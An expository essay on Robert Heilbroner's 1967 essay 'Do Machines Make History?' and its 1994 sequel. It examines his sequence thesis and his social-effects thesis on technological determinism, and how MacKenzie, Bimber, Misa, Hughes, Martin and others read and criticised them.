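# Robert Heilbroner's "Do Machines Make History?" (1967) and its 1994 sequel

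## Heilbroner's question and his case for a fixed sequence of technologies

Robert Heilbroner (1919–2005) was an American economist who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He was best known for *The Worldly Philosophers* (1953), a survey of the great economists that sold nearly four million copies. In July 1967 the journal *Technology and Culture* published his eleven-page essay on technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, that it shapes society, or both. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) found some truth in both claims but also found that much of the evidence was missing. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, calls the essay a classic and credits it with renewing the debate among historians of technology. The same volume contains the sequel, "Technological Determinism Revisited".

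### Marx's mills and the two halves of determinism

Heilbroner opens the essay with a line from Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*, which says that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. The line illustrates Marx's reply to the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who in Marx's account treated the categories of economics as timeless principles. Marx argued that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen. When they acquire new productive forces, they change how they earn their living, and with it all their social relations.

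MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, points out that the line was an aside in a discussion of economic concepts and may be historically wrong. The medievalist Marc Bloch found signs that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, because a central water-mill made it easier for them to exact dues. MacKenzie also doubts that Marx was a technological determinist in any strong sense. Heilbroner nevertheless took the aphorism at face value as a statement of the theory he wanted to examine.

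MacKenzie separates that theory into two parts. The first is that machines make history, meaning that technical change causes social change and is its most important cause. The second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes. Calling technology the "prime mover" of history requires both, but someone can hold the first without the second. For example, they might think that the factory remade English society and also that English society, with its markets and property law, produced the factory.

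Heilbroner began by narrowing his subject to the effect of technology on the socioeconomic order. He set aside the effect of weapons on political history, the effect of machines on social attitudes (such as that of radio and television in politics), and the role of technology in daily life in different ages. He asked whether medieval technology brought about feudalism, whether industrial technology is the necessary and sufficient condition for capitalism, and whether the computer and the atom will bring a new social order.

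Even this was too broad for him to attack directly, so he split it into two stages. If the hand-mill gives us feudalism and the steam-mill capitalism, then technological change moves social history, and the first stage is to explain technology's own "laws of motion", or why it evolves in the sequence it does. The second stage is to explain the word "gives", meaning the steps by which a way of producing things affects the relations between people. His answer to the second, called the social-effects thesis here, is that a given technology imposes a pattern of work and social relations. The question of sequence comes first because, if machines shaped societies but arrived in no particular order, the theory would trace social history back to a series of accidents.

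### The sequence thesis

Heilbroner answers the first question with the sequence thesis, that productive technology advances through stages in one order. He believed the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because it was the next stage in a technical conquest of nature that has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society must pass through the age of the hand-mill before that of the steam-mill, master the steam-mill before moving on to the hydroelectric plant, and live through the age of electricity before entering that of nuclear power.

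These machines stand for whole eras. Later in the essay, Heilbroner uses the hand-mill to mean late medieval technology in general and the steam-mill to mean nineteenth-century technology. The list has to be read this loosely because it has no separate entry for the water-mill that Bloch's lords preferred.

Heilbroner attached three reservations to the claim before defending it. Some societies have no interest in developing a technology of production, or devote less energy to it than others. Societies also develop technology in different directions. And discovering a machine is different from applying it as a technology. Hero of Alexandria, an ancient Greek engineer, described a steam engine, the aeolipile, long before anyone built a steam-mill. Heilbroner thought these reservations concerned how technology adapts to the institutions around it and did not affect the order of stages. So he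 restricted the thesis to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology".

The restriction makes the thesis harder to refute, because only a society that developed its own productive technology in a different order would count against it. A people that keeps its stone tools is not a counterexample, because it never started on the sequence. On a strict reading, neither is a country that buys its first power station from abroad, because it did not originate the technology. The restriction also distinguishes the thesis from the claim that technical change is fully autonomous, since a society may decide whether to develop technology and how fast, but not in what order.

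### Three signs of an order

Heilbroner offered three pieces of what he called suggestive evidence that technologies develop in a fixed sequence.

Heilbroner's first piece of evidence is simultaneous invention, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery at about the same time. The textbook case is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both discovered. Heilbroner took this to mean that discovery moves along "a well-defined frontier of knowledge rather than in grab-bag fashion". The reasoning is that if two people reach the same result without knowing of each other's work, it cannot be due to one exceptional mind and must depend partly on what was available to both.

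Heilbroner cited a 1961 paper on multiple discovery by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery". Merton's claim was stronger than Heilbroner needed. *Classics in Historiography of Science* reports that Merton considered all scientific discoveries to be multiples in principle, so that a discovery made only once needs special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, much of whose work remained unknown after his death until other scientists made the same discoveries. Merton (1963) lists scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had already drawn attention to multiples over the previous century and a half.

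Heilbroner admitted that "simultaneity" is an impressionistic idea, and for a sceptical view he referred readers to *The Sources of Invention*, a book by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. Jewkes, an Oxford economist, summarised the inquiry in an article that the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) reprinted. According to FEE's *The Sources of Invention* (1958), the inquiry covered about sixty twentieth-century inventions, and its clearest conclusion was that no simple generalisation fits them. More than half came largely from individuals working on their own behalf or with a free hand, and chance played a part in several, including polyethylene. These findings are a problem for the view that invention follows a rule, but the sixty cases also include near-simultaneous inventions. Inventors in Britain and Germany developed the jet engine at almost the same time, as did a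 German institute and some American companies with low-pressure methods of making polyethylene.

Because of this vagueness, Heilbroner added a related phenomenon, the "clustering" of inventions. His source was S. Colum Gilfillan, an American student of invention. Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2010) describes Gilfillan as a colleague of the sociologist William Ogburn, and both men opposed the idea that inventions come from a few great men. Gilfillan complained that people still held a "cataclysmic rather than evolutionary theory" of where inventions come from. In the passage Heilbroner quotes, Gilfillan counts 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting, four ways of making uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. If each arose without a cause, he asks, why do they arrive in groups that serve the same function?

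The clusters are good evidence that invention is not random, but less clearly evidence that technology advances along a single avenue. Twenty-one ways of flying suggest that a common purpose, or a social cause such as common demand, prompted many different solutions.

Ogburn's views show that a person can accept the first idea and reject a close relative of the second. He used duplicate inventions to argue that the state of a culture largely determines which inventions people make, but Godin records that he considered the theory of inevitable successive stages disproved. He did not contradict Heilbroner outright, because he was talking about stages in social institutions, such as those the Victorian evolutionists had proposed.

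The second sign is the absence of technological leaps. Heilbroner wrote that every invention goes beyond what existed before, but that most advances look incremental, "particularly in retrospect". He gave two deliberately exaggerated examples: nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. On the whole, he thought productive technology had developed fairly smoothly and continuously. This is the only one of the three signs for which he cited no source.

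Heilbroner's third piece of evidence is that technical progress had always seemed "intrinsically predictable". He suggested that many scientists would be willing to make general predictions about technological capability twenty-five or even fifty years ahead, which would be odd if technology arrived by chance. Technological forecasting has a long and sometimes ludicrous history, and he did not believe that anyone could draw up a timetable of future discoveries or rule out surprises.

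Heilbroner's footnote cites evidence on both sides. Jewkes and his co-authors compiled what he calls a catalogue of chastening mistakes. Against it he set two sober efforts, Francis Bello's forecast of the technology of the 1960s in *Fortune* and an essay by the sociologist Daniel Bell on the study of the future. He added that modern forecasters project likely avenues of scientific advance, or the functions that technology will serve, and don't judge whether a specific machine is feasible. This restriction makes the claim more believable but weaker. Scientists' willingness to predict also doesn't show that they have predicted correctly.

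### Two constraints: knowledge and skill

The three signs suggest that technology has a "structured" history but don't explain what gives it that structure. Heilbroner proposed two constraints that could do so. This is the stronger part of his case because it supplies a mechanism.

One constraint on technology is the knowledge an age has accumulated. Practice can lag well behind that knowledge, and Heilbroner noted that the technology of the hand-mill was nowhere near the frontier of what medieval people knew. But people can rarely build what depends on facts nobody knows, although experiment may advance knowledge and technology together in small steps. On his account, this constraint loosened from the middle of the nineteenth century as knowledge grew, and the electrical, chemical, aeronautical, electronic, nuclear and space stages arrived in succession.

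Heilbroner saw that this raises the same question about knowledge, because if knowledge could grow in any order, so could the technology that depends on it. In a footnote he called this "a very uncertain question" but suggested that scientific understanding had developed, in broad outline, in a roughly parallel sequence in classical Greece, China, the high Arabian culture and the West since the Renaissance. The comparison would be stronger evidence if the four cases were independent. Arabic scholars worked from Greek texts, and Renaissance Europe drew on both, so China is the closest to an independent case.

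The other constraint is material competence, an age's level of technical skill. Heilbroner's main example is the steam engine. Making one requires some knowledge of the elastic properties of steam and the ability to cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy. Hero's engine did not meet the second requirement. It was a single expensive toy, much easier to make than engines that deliver power effectively at a reasonable cost. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit the cylinder. However well people understood steam, they could not develop an industrial technology until they had a metal-working technology and at least the beginnings of a machine-tool industry.

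The calculator that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century is an example of a single machine that failed. Heilbroner calls it "a machine born too soon". But he thought competence involved more than the ability to make a particular device. When one key machine or method changes, many other industries must be able to adapt what they make or how they make it. He called this requirement technological congruence, borrowing the phrase from Richard LaPiere's *Social Change* (1965).

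Heilbroner extended his argument from congruence to capital. Industries can co-operate in producing the equipment for a higher stage of technology only if they are specialised enough, which depends on the division of labour. The division of labour depends to a considerable degree on the size of a society's capital stock, its tools, plant and machinery. Capital accumulates slowly, and industry gradually diversifies as it does. The pace of accumulation therefore limits what people can make, in addition to the limits of knowledge and skill.

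Heilbroner uses Hero's engine to make two different points, so it is less clear evidence than it looks. In his reservations, he uses it to show that a society may discover a machine and not apply it. In his discussion of material competence, he uses it to show that a single machine can exist long before people have the skill to build a technology on it. Both explanations may be true, and later in the essay he remarks that slave labour seems generally to inhibit the use of machinery, which would favour the first. But if Alexandria lacked the incentive to industrialise, its failure to do so is little evidence of whether it had the competence.

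The step to capital raises a similar difficulty, because the speed at which a society accumulates capital and the way the owners of capital spend it depend on economic institutions. Heilbroner's mechanism therefore includes a social cause. The order of technologies could still be fixed, but it cannot depend on technical facts alone.

The constraints also mean only that some things must come before others, such as accurate metal-working before efficient steam engines and knowledge of the atom before nuclear power. They do not establish a single avenue, because when two technologies have the same prerequisites, either might come first, or one might never come. Nobody could have built a hydroelectric plant without knowing about electricity, but it is less clear why a society must first have mastered steam, unless steam was the only way to build up the necessary industry and capital. Heilbroner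 does not argue that it was.

Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question and acknowledged that he was speculating. He thought the three signs fell well short of proof and at best supported a *prima facie* case. By the end of the argument, he had softened his claim from "one and only one grand avenue" to a "roughly ordered progression", which he thought logical enough to justify further empirical work. He still held that it was no accident that the steam-mill followed the hand-mill, and that the constraints of knowledge and capability made the development of productive technology predictable, at least in principle.

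He also granted that reasoning about technical sequences can easily be faulted as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the mistake of assuming that one thing caused another because it came first. The steam-mill did come after the hand-mill, but that fits equally well with a fixed sequence and with one that could have gone differently. Telling these apart would require comparing societies that developed their machines separately to see whether the order was the same. Heilbroner sketched such a comparison for science in his footnote, but not for technology.

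## How machines shape society: the 1967 answer and the 1994 revision

Showing that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill would not explain how a mill can "give" anyone a society, as Marx's aphorism claims. Heilbroner thought this question was at least as hard as the question of sequence, and he narrowed it too. He set culture aside and considered only the relations that production requires: who does the work, where and when they do it, and who gives the orders. Within those limits, he wrote, a society's technology "imposes a determinate pattern of social relations" on it.

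Heilbroner supported this with a line from *The German Ideology*, where Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote that an industrial stage always goes together with a certain "mode of cooperation", or social stage. This is closer to Heilbroner's position than the aphorism about lords and capitalists, because it concerns how people work together and does not specify who owns the mill.

### Workers and supervisors

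Heilbroner argues that a technology shapes working life by requiring a particular kind of labour force and a particular system of supervision.

The hand-mill required skilled or semi-skilled craftsmen, who could work at home or in a small workshop and whose hours and seasons varied considerably. The steam-mill required semi-skilled or unskilled operatives, who could work only at the factory while the machinery was running. This was partly because one engine drove many machines, so people had to gather where it was and start when someone turned it on. The electronic technology of Heilbroner's own time partly reversed this change by requiring a steadily higher proportion of skilled attendants. He expected automation to change the mix of skills and the place of work again, and perhaps to drastically cut the labour time needed for production.

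Supervision also changed, from a man working for a master in the eighteenth-century handicraft shop to a body of men confronting a manager in the nineteenth-century factory. Heilbroner thought the semi-automated plant of the 1960s, through which materials flow continuously, had yet another internal structure. He said little about it except that more intricate production needs a more complex system of controls to keep it working.

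These comparisons are between whole eras, and Heilbroner cites no study of a particular workshop or factory to support them. They are most convincing about where and when people worked, which can be explained by the engine itself. They are less convincing about rank, because although somebody has to co-ordinate a factory, a steam engine doesn't determine whether the owners appoint that person or the workers elect one.

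The comparisons also show no steady trend in skill, which falls from the hand-mill to the steam-mill and then rises again. So even if technologies arrive in a fixed order, their social effects need not all move in the same direction. Predicting what the next technology would require of workers would mean examining that technology rather than extending the previous trend.

### Why Marx should have written "manager"

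Heilbroner then asked whether this amounts to Marx's claim that the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. He thought the way a society organises production strongly implies something about its classes, but warned against tracing political effects to economic functions alone. His counterexample was the Soviet Union, which called itself socialist although its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. He wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager.

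The correction separates two roles that one person can fill. A capitalist owns the mill and takes the profit, while a manager co-ordinates the work. If the same man does both, nobody can tell from his factory which role the machinery requires. Soviet factories used roughly the same technology without private capitalists, but they still had managers. This suggests that large-scale machinery requires a manager but not a capitalist.

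This comparison is a better kind of evidence than Heilbroner had for the sequence thesis, where he didn't directly compare any societies' technologies. But it covers only two countries, and it depends on the assumption that Soviet factories had managers because of their machines, rather than because Soviet planners copied Western management methods along with Western equipment.

Heilbroner was less sure how far technology's influence extends beyond the factory. He asked whether capitalism alone or all industrial societies produce anomie, the sociologists' term for a breakdown of shared norms, and the "organization man", the employee who fits his life to a large bureaucracy. He had ruled such questions out of the essay, but he remarked that, on superficial evidence, the similar technologies of Russia and America seemed to be producing similar social phenomena.

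Heilbroner therefore applied the social-effects thesis more strongly to some features of society than to others. If we knew the technical core of society fifty years ahead, he wrote, we could work out what skills and supervision it would need and might get a hint of its sociological character, but we might be unable to describe its politics. He could not say whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but he was confident that it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat.

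### Soft determinism and William James

Even inside the workplace, Heilbroner saw a danger of crediting visible machines with changes that had less visible causes. His example came from Gilfillan, the student of invention he had cited earlier. Engineers liked to say that the typewriter brought women into offices and, together with the typesetting machine, made the great modern newspaper possible. Gilfillan replied that Japan had women office workers and great newspapers with practically no help from either machine. The Japanese case shows that the machines were not necessary for these changes, though they may have hastened them in America.

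A more serious difficulty is that people who design machines have to consider how educated the workforce is and what it costs to employ, so a machine will "reflect, as much as mould" the social relations of work. If an engineer designs a loom for unskilled workers because their labour is cheap, the mill that buys it will need unskilled workers. A historian who later finds unskilled workers running the loom might conclude that the loom created the demand for them, when low wages had already shaped its design.

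Because of these cautions, Heilbroner adopted what the philosopher William James called a "soft determinism" about machines' influence on social relations. He thought the cautions qualified his thesis without refuting it, and that technology still strongly affected how a society organises production.

James had used the phrase critically in "The Dilemma of Determinism", an 1884 lecture on free will. He contrasted hard determinists, who spoke openly of fate and necessity, with soft determinists, who also believed that causes fix every act but still called people free. James thought this was an evasion because it kept the word "freedom" but denied what he cared about, the possibility that things might turn out otherwise.

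Heilbroner borrowed the name "soft determinism" for a different view. James's soft determinist fully accepts determinism and only describes it more gently, whereas Heilbroner's believes that technology is one strong influence among several. This view can leave open whether all the influences together fix the result, so James's objection does not apply to it. But "soft" doesn't specify how strong technology's influence is, and Heilbroner offers no way to measure it.

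### Three concessions

Until this point, Heilbroner had mostly put off the ways in which society acts on technology. He now collected them as three concessions.

Heilbroner conceded that invention is itself a social activity, which some societies pursue and others do not. He briefly cited peoples of the Kalahari and New Guinea who had kept a neolithic technology; the Arab world, whose technical proficiency had been high and then declined; and classical China, which developed expertise in some fields but neglected production. He admitted that scholars knew extremely little about what encourages or discourages technical effort, though he called a book by the economist Everett Hagen an interesting attempt to find a social cause.

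He also conceded that incentives influence the direction of technical advance. His main example is the system of interchangeable parts, in which workers make components so alike that each fits any copy of the product. Manufacturers introduced the system in France and then, independently, in England, but it did not take root in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. Heilbroner attributed its success in America mainly to government support and to its appeal in a society with high labour costs and no guild traditions. He concluded that the general level of technology may follow its own path while society influences where people apply it.

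The example weakens that distinction somewhat. Heilbroner took it from a history of machine tools, and he had argued earlier that no industrial technology was possible until a machine-tool industry had begun to form. If government support and wage levels help decide whether a new way of making machinery takes hold, they affect more than how technology is used, and may also affect when a society can reach the next stage and which society reaches it first. The stages could still come in the same order, but the "general level" of technology would depend partly on social policy.

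Finally, Heilbroner conceded that a new technology has to suit the economy and institutions around it, as well as the surrounding technology. Labour-saving machinery has little appeal where labour is plentiful and cheap, and nobody will take up mass production without a mass market. Expensive labour seems to speed up the use of machines, and he cited H. J. Habakkuk's comparison of British and American technology in the nineteenth century to support this. In these cases society influences technology largely through prices, because employers weigh the cost of a machine against the wages it will save.

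Heilbroner admitted that such reflections make it tempting to discard technological determinism as false or misleading, as the economist Alvin Hansen had done in a 1921 article. Heilbroner instead moved technology from its "undeserved position" as the first mover of history to the role of a mediating factor, which acts on society and is acted on by it. He thought this described technology's influence more precisely without dismissing it.

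Heilbroner retreats further than his tone suggests. He now accepts that technical change has social causes, so technology can no longer be a "prime mover" by MacKenzie's definition. He has also stopped arguing that technology is generally the most important cause of social change in history. He keeps the narrower claim that machines have strong and regular effects on how people organise work.

### High capitalism and low socialism

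If technology is only a mediating factor, it is puzzling that so many people experience it as an outside force. Heilbroner had said at the start that he wanted to explain history by technological determinism and also to explain technological determinism historically. He took up the second aim in the last part of the essay, limiting himself to Western society since 1700, the period in which he thought technology was clearly a major historic force.

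His explanation begins with the market system based on private property. Until it emerged, he argued, no institution could systematically direct people's inventiveness towards production. Late mercantilist society was also slowly opening up, and the new technology gave socially ambitious people their best chance to rise. So while the steam-mill gave us the industrial capitalist, as Marx said, "the rising inventor-manufacturer" also gave us the steam-mill.

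The market then governed how technology spread. Suppose one cotton manufacturer installs a cheaper process and lowers his prices. His competitors must install it too or lose their customers, so the whole trade soon changes without anyone deciding that it should. Each manufacturer has made a choice, but the result looks like an impersonal force to the workers and even to the manufacturers. Heilbroner added that laissez-faire, the doctrine that governments should leave markets alone, seriously inhibited the political control that could have softened the disruption. From the middle of the nineteenth century, organised science also became an increasingly important source of technical change.

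Under these conditions technical advance seems to arrive "mysteriously", although society generates it. Heilbroner expected the same of a socialism that aims to maximise production or minimise costs, since it would, like capitalism, adopt whatever technique raised output. He therefore called technological determinism a problem of a particular epoch, "high capitalism and low socialism", in which people have released the forces of technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding them.

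This is the most original argument in the essay, and it changes the meaning of the title's question, because how far machines make history now depends on a society's institutions. Machines would shape history less in a society with strong public control over technology, even if it used the same machines as other societies. The argument also explains why determinism is popular without assuming that it is true, since people who cannot influence technical change have good reason to describe it as inevitable.

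The market explanation fits less easily with the sequence thesis. It can show why technical change is fast and hard to resist, but not why one machine comes before another. Heilbroner still relied on the limits of knowledge and skill to explain that order, and those limits would apply with or without a market.

In 1967 Heilbroner wrote that the question of how machines affect history would remain relevant until there was far more public control over technology than existed then. He believed that society's surrender to market forces was waning while its subservience to "the scientific ethos" was growing. He expected technical change to be at least as fast as before, and he foresaw pressure towards a much more organised and deliberately controlled society. But such a society does not necessarily control its technology, since its planners may devote themselves to fitting people to whatever machines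 appear.

### The 1994 chapter and Martin's account of it

Heilbroner's second essay on the subject came out of a 1989 workshop on technological determinism at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT Press published the resulting volume in 1994 and included both the 1967 essay and his new chapter. Brian Martin, a science and technology studies scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, reviewed the book in 1996 and asked why anyone had bothered with determinism when historians of technology widely rejected it. He concluded from the book that historians had to keep dealing with the idea because it remained well entrenched in the wider culture, especially in the United States.

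The editors also saw a political reason. Smith calls the issue crucial for democratic theory, because historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally find them to be social products, which democratic controls can influence. Heilbroner ended his 1967 essay on a similar point, although he thought most of the necessary controls did not yet exist.

According to Martin, Heilbroner uses the new chapter to reconsider his position, "backtracking towards a 'soft determinism'" in which technology and society affect each other. Martin writes only this one sentence about the chapter, and does not explain how Heilbroner now thought machines change people's behaviour, or whether he thought they do so through prices and economic self-interest. In the 1967 essay, Heilbroner had already used prices to explain which machines employers adopt, but he explained how those machines then change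 people's lives by what each technology requires of its workers and supervisors.

"Backtracking" is a doubtful description in any case, because the 1967 essay already contains both the phrase "soft determinism" and the idea of mutual influence. Conley, in *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, a set of course notes on the volume, classes the 1967 essay as a soft or mediating view. If Heilbroner did retreat in the new chapter, it must have been on some other point. That point is most likely the fixed order of technologies, because in 1967 he applied "soft determinism" only to the effect of machines on social relations and defended the fixed order separately. Martin does not report that he gave up the fixed order.

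Martin's summary of the 1967 essay has a similar problem. It says that Heilbroner found one-directional development "under capitalism, and only capitalism", and that the autonomous working of the market produced it. But Heilbroner applied the sequence thesis to every society interested in originating and applying productive technology, and his sequence begins with the medieval hand-mill, well before industrial capitalism. He did limit his argument about technology appearing as an impersonal force to a particular period, but even there he included some forms of socialism.

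Martin seems to have combined the two arguments, which is understandable because the essay ends with capitalism and the market. But only the history of capitalist economies could test Martin's version of the thesis, while evidence from pre-capitalist societies could also count against Heilbroner's.

Martin also complains that the volume as a whole gives too much weight to the market and too little to the state's role in directing technology. The criticism is partly fair to the reprinted essay, because Heilbroner's account of the period since 1700 treats government mainly as a missing control. But his best example of social influence, the success of interchangeable parts in America, depended heavily on government support.

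By 1994 the phrase "soft determinism" had also taken on a broader meaning. Conley reports that the volume's introduction calls determinism "hard" when the power to bring about change lies in technological advances themselves, and "soft" when technology is part of a social, economic, political and cultural matrix. Almost any historian could accept the soft version, and Martin remarks that mutual interaction "seems to be the standard position". He still distinguishes Heilbroner from most of the other contributors, largely on the basis of scale, since Heilbroner was concerned with broad historical trends and most of the others with the contingencies and variations of technological change.

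## How later writers read and used the two essays

In 1984 MacKenzie took the phrase "machines make history" from Heilbroner's title and asked whether Marx had believed either that claim or the claim that technical change has no social causes. Other scholars then asked whether Heilbroner was a determinist and whether his two theses hold for particular machines and places.

### Marx and the "Marxian paradigm"

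Heilbroner called the aphorism about the mills "the basic Marxian paradigm". MacKenzie objects to that label partly on grounds of vocabulary. Readers who see Marx as a determinist usually rely on his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, which links a society's relations of production to the stage its "material forces of production" have reached. The preface makes Marx a technological determinist only if those forces are the same thing as technology. But Marx counted human labour power among these forces, including skill and knowledge, and he thought human work differed from a spider's or a bee's because people plan what they make. William Shaw, who defends a determinist reading, concedes that Marx's view is a "productive-force determinism", a view on which people make history at least as much as machines do.

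MacKenzie finds even less support for the idea that technology develops on its own. Marx discussed machinery at length in *Capital*, and argued there that social relations shaped the technology of large-scale mechanised production. Bloch's feudal lords are a medieval example, since they tried to suppress hand-mills in favour of the mill that suited feudalism. MacKenzie doesn't deny that some Marxists were determinists. In 1921, for example, the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin wrote that the development of technology determines the form of society.

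This is a good argument about Marx, but it weakens Heilbroner's case only to a limited extent, because his two theses could be true even if Marx held neither. Heilbroner also came close to Marx's view in *Capital* when he wrote that the inventor-manufacturer gave us the steam-mill. Bloch's evidence is relevant to the social-effects thesis, but Heilbroner had already acknowledged that machines reflect social relations as well as shape them.

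MacKenzie's discussion of the word "determine" is more useful for judging the essay. He borrows the critic Raymond Williams's distinction between compelling an outcome and setting limits within which people act. Heilbroner's constraints of knowledge and skill set limits, which explain why nobody drew power from the atom in 1700 but don't oblige anyone to build a reactor once it becomes possible. Heilbroner's thesis about social effects requires technology to compel an outcome, because he says that it "imposes" a pattern of work, so evidence that technology sets limits is not enough to establish the thesis.

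### Bimber's test

Bruce Bimber, an American political scientist, thought people used the term "technological determinism" for three different ideas. He set them out in a 1990 article on Marx and again in a chapter of the 1994 volume, which Martin summarises.

In the normative account, standards such as efficiency and productivity have become independent of political and ethical values. A firm might adopt whatever machine raises output without anyone asking whether the result is fair. Bimber doesn't count this as *technological* determinism, because the cause is what people have come to value. In the unintended-consequences account, nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology. That may well be true, but an unforeseen effect isn't necessarily inevitable, so this account isn't deterministic.

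Only the "nomological", or law-like, account passes both parts of the test. On this account, technology causes social practices in a regular way, so a society with a given technology will develop the corresponding practices. Bimber added that "technology" must mean artefacts alone. If it also covers production processes, the causes include social arrangements as well as machines. He concluded that a theory of history meeting these conditions would be implausible and wanted scholars to stop using the language of determinism for the social consequences of technology.

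One review of Smith's volume treats Heilbroner's essay as representative of the law-like account. The essay's opening supports this reading, since Heilbroner looks for technology's "laws of motion" and then says that technology imposes a "determinate pattern" of social relations. But his final position does not meet Bimber's test. He counts the skills of an age, its division of labour and its stock of capital as technology, which is much more than artefacts. He also says that wages and education affect the design of machines, and he ends by calling technology a mediating factor.

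The last part of the essay is closer to the normative account. Heilbroner says that technology seems to act on its own under capitalism and under a socialism "based on maximizing production or minimizing costs". A society that pursued other goals might not experience technology this way. He kept parts of the law-like theory he examined, but he explained why people find it convincing by pointing to their institutions and aims. The sequence thesis is still law-like in form, although it concerns the order of technologies, while Bimber's category concerns their effects on society.

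### The question of scale

Thomas Misa suggested in 1988 that the disagreement over technological determinism depended partly on how closely scholars looked. His review essay, *How Machines Make History, and How Historians (And Others) Help Them to Do So*, covered about ten years of work in several fields. Philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic determinists. Business historians emphasised technology's role in shaping the modern firm, while labour historians described workers who blunted, transformed or rejected the machines that managers tried to introduce. Urban historians and historians of science and technology fell in between.

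Misa argued that whether writers gave technology a causal role in history depended more on their scale of analysis than on their discipline. Those who took a broad, "macro" view gave it that role, which he held was absent and not even possible in close-up, "micro" studies. If he is right, determinism may owe a lot to the historian's distance from events. A broad history can show factories following the spread of the steam engine, but it is much harder to say that the engine caused what happened when a closer study shows owners who hesitated and workers who refused.

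This applies to both of Heilbroner's theses, since he compares whole eras and rarely examines individual workshops. He was aware of the problem, at least for science. In the footnote suggesting that scientific understanding had grown in a similar order in several cultures, he said the parallel held only if one looked "to broad outlines and not to inner detail".

But a pattern can be real even if nobody can see it in a single case. An insurer may predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones. Heilbroner's argument about markets is similar, because the effect of competition appears only across a whole trade.

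Misa's claim also seems too strong when applied to the sequence thesis. Watt and Boulton's trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder is a close-up case in which technical limits delayed a machine. But it isn't evidence that machines change society, which is the part of determinism that Misa's argument threatens most.

In his chapter for Smith's volume, Misa recommended studying a middle level, between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state. He thought scholars had the best chance there of seeing society and technology shape each other. Heilbroner writes little about this level. He moves from the mill to the whole economy, with only a few remarks about how industries adapt to each other.

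### Hughes and technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, emphasized time. He developed his view through a study of electric power published in 1983. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that the technology's course depended on social pressures and constraints as well as on what the science and materials made possible. The technology did not drive itself, and inventors' discoveries were only part of what drove it.

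Hughes called the later stage of this process technological momentum. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, describes the large systems he had in mind, such as electricity supply and the airline industry, as networks of people and devices. When an electricity system is new, its builders can still choose between different designs. Decades later, it includes power stations, trained engineers, household appliances and investors expecting returns, and a change to any one part affects the rest. Hughes therefore thought that social constructivism, which explains technologies by the choices, interests and meanings of social groups, worked better for young systems and determinism worked better for mature ones.

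Momentum bears mainly on the social-effects thesis. It offers a reason, which Heilbroner's "soft determinism" lacked, why technology's influence should be weak at one time and strong at another. It has much less to do with the sequence thesis, because the fact that a mature system is hard to redirect doesn't show which system had to come before it.

Heilbroner already had part of the explanation for why an old stage of technology might stay in place. His requirement of technological congruence was that many industries must adapt before a new key machine can come into general use. He used it to explain why a new stage arrives late, but didn't consider that industries that have adapted also have a reason to resist the next change.

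Heilbroner and Hughes differ on what would give people more control over technology. Heilbroner blamed the lack of control on weak public institutions in a particular period, so stronger institutions should help with old and new technologies alike. For Hughes, the age of the system also matters. A weak government that acted early might have real influence over a new electricity network, which even a capable government would find hard to redirect once it matured. These views are compatible, but someone who accepted only Heilbroner's could wait to act until a system had become hard to change.

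### Printing, wheels and farming before industry

Two historians in the 1994 volume looked mainly at preindustrial or non-Western cases. Richard Bulliet wrote about block printing, horse harnessing and wheeled transport in Islamic countries. According to Martin, Bulliet found that social barriers kept all three out of mainstream culture.

Block printing is a particularly good case because it was a working trade for centuries, unlike Hero's steam engine, which Heilbroner could dismiss as a toy. Richardson (2022), in *A New Narrative of Premodern Afro-Eurasian Printing*, dates its use in the Islamic world from the tenth century to the mid-fifteenth. The printers she identifies were *ghurabā'*, members of a minority whose history she connects with that of the Roma. They engraved blocks of wood or tin and printed amulets with verses from the Qur'an, prayers and the names of God. About seventy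 amulets survive, including at least eight sets of duplicates. Some sheets carry the same impression twice because nobody cut them apart.

Printing had few uses beyond amulets. Printers made certificates for pilgrims to Mecca in the early thirteenth century, and in 1294 the Mongol ruler of Iran issued printed paper money for a few months, which disrupted local markets. Jewish refugees from Iberia opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, but Muslims did not receive the sultan's permission to run one until 1727.

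Secrecy may partly explain why most Muslims did not take up printing, since the amulet sellers wanted customers to believe they had written each amulet by hand. But in the thirteenth century al-Jawbarī revealed the method in a book that remained popular for centuries, and the majority still did not take it up. Richardson suggests that printing's association with low-status minorities may have been enough to put most Muslims off.

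The case of block printing counts against a broad version of the social-effects thesis. If printing imposed a particular kind of society, five centuries of it should have changed society more than they did. Heilbroner's narrower version, about the work itself, fits the case better, although the technique allowed a way of working without requiring it. Block printing was portable and needed no fixed workshop, so printers could settle or travel as they liked.

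The comparison supports the sequence thesis fairly well. Richardson reports that paper came before block printing in China, the Islamic lands and Europe. Movable type followed block printing by about four centuries in China and a few decades in Europe. Heilbroner would expect this order, though the pace differed greatly. But the regions are not independent tests, because techniques and goods travelled along the trade routes between them. It is also to be expected that paper came before printing, since the printers used paper.

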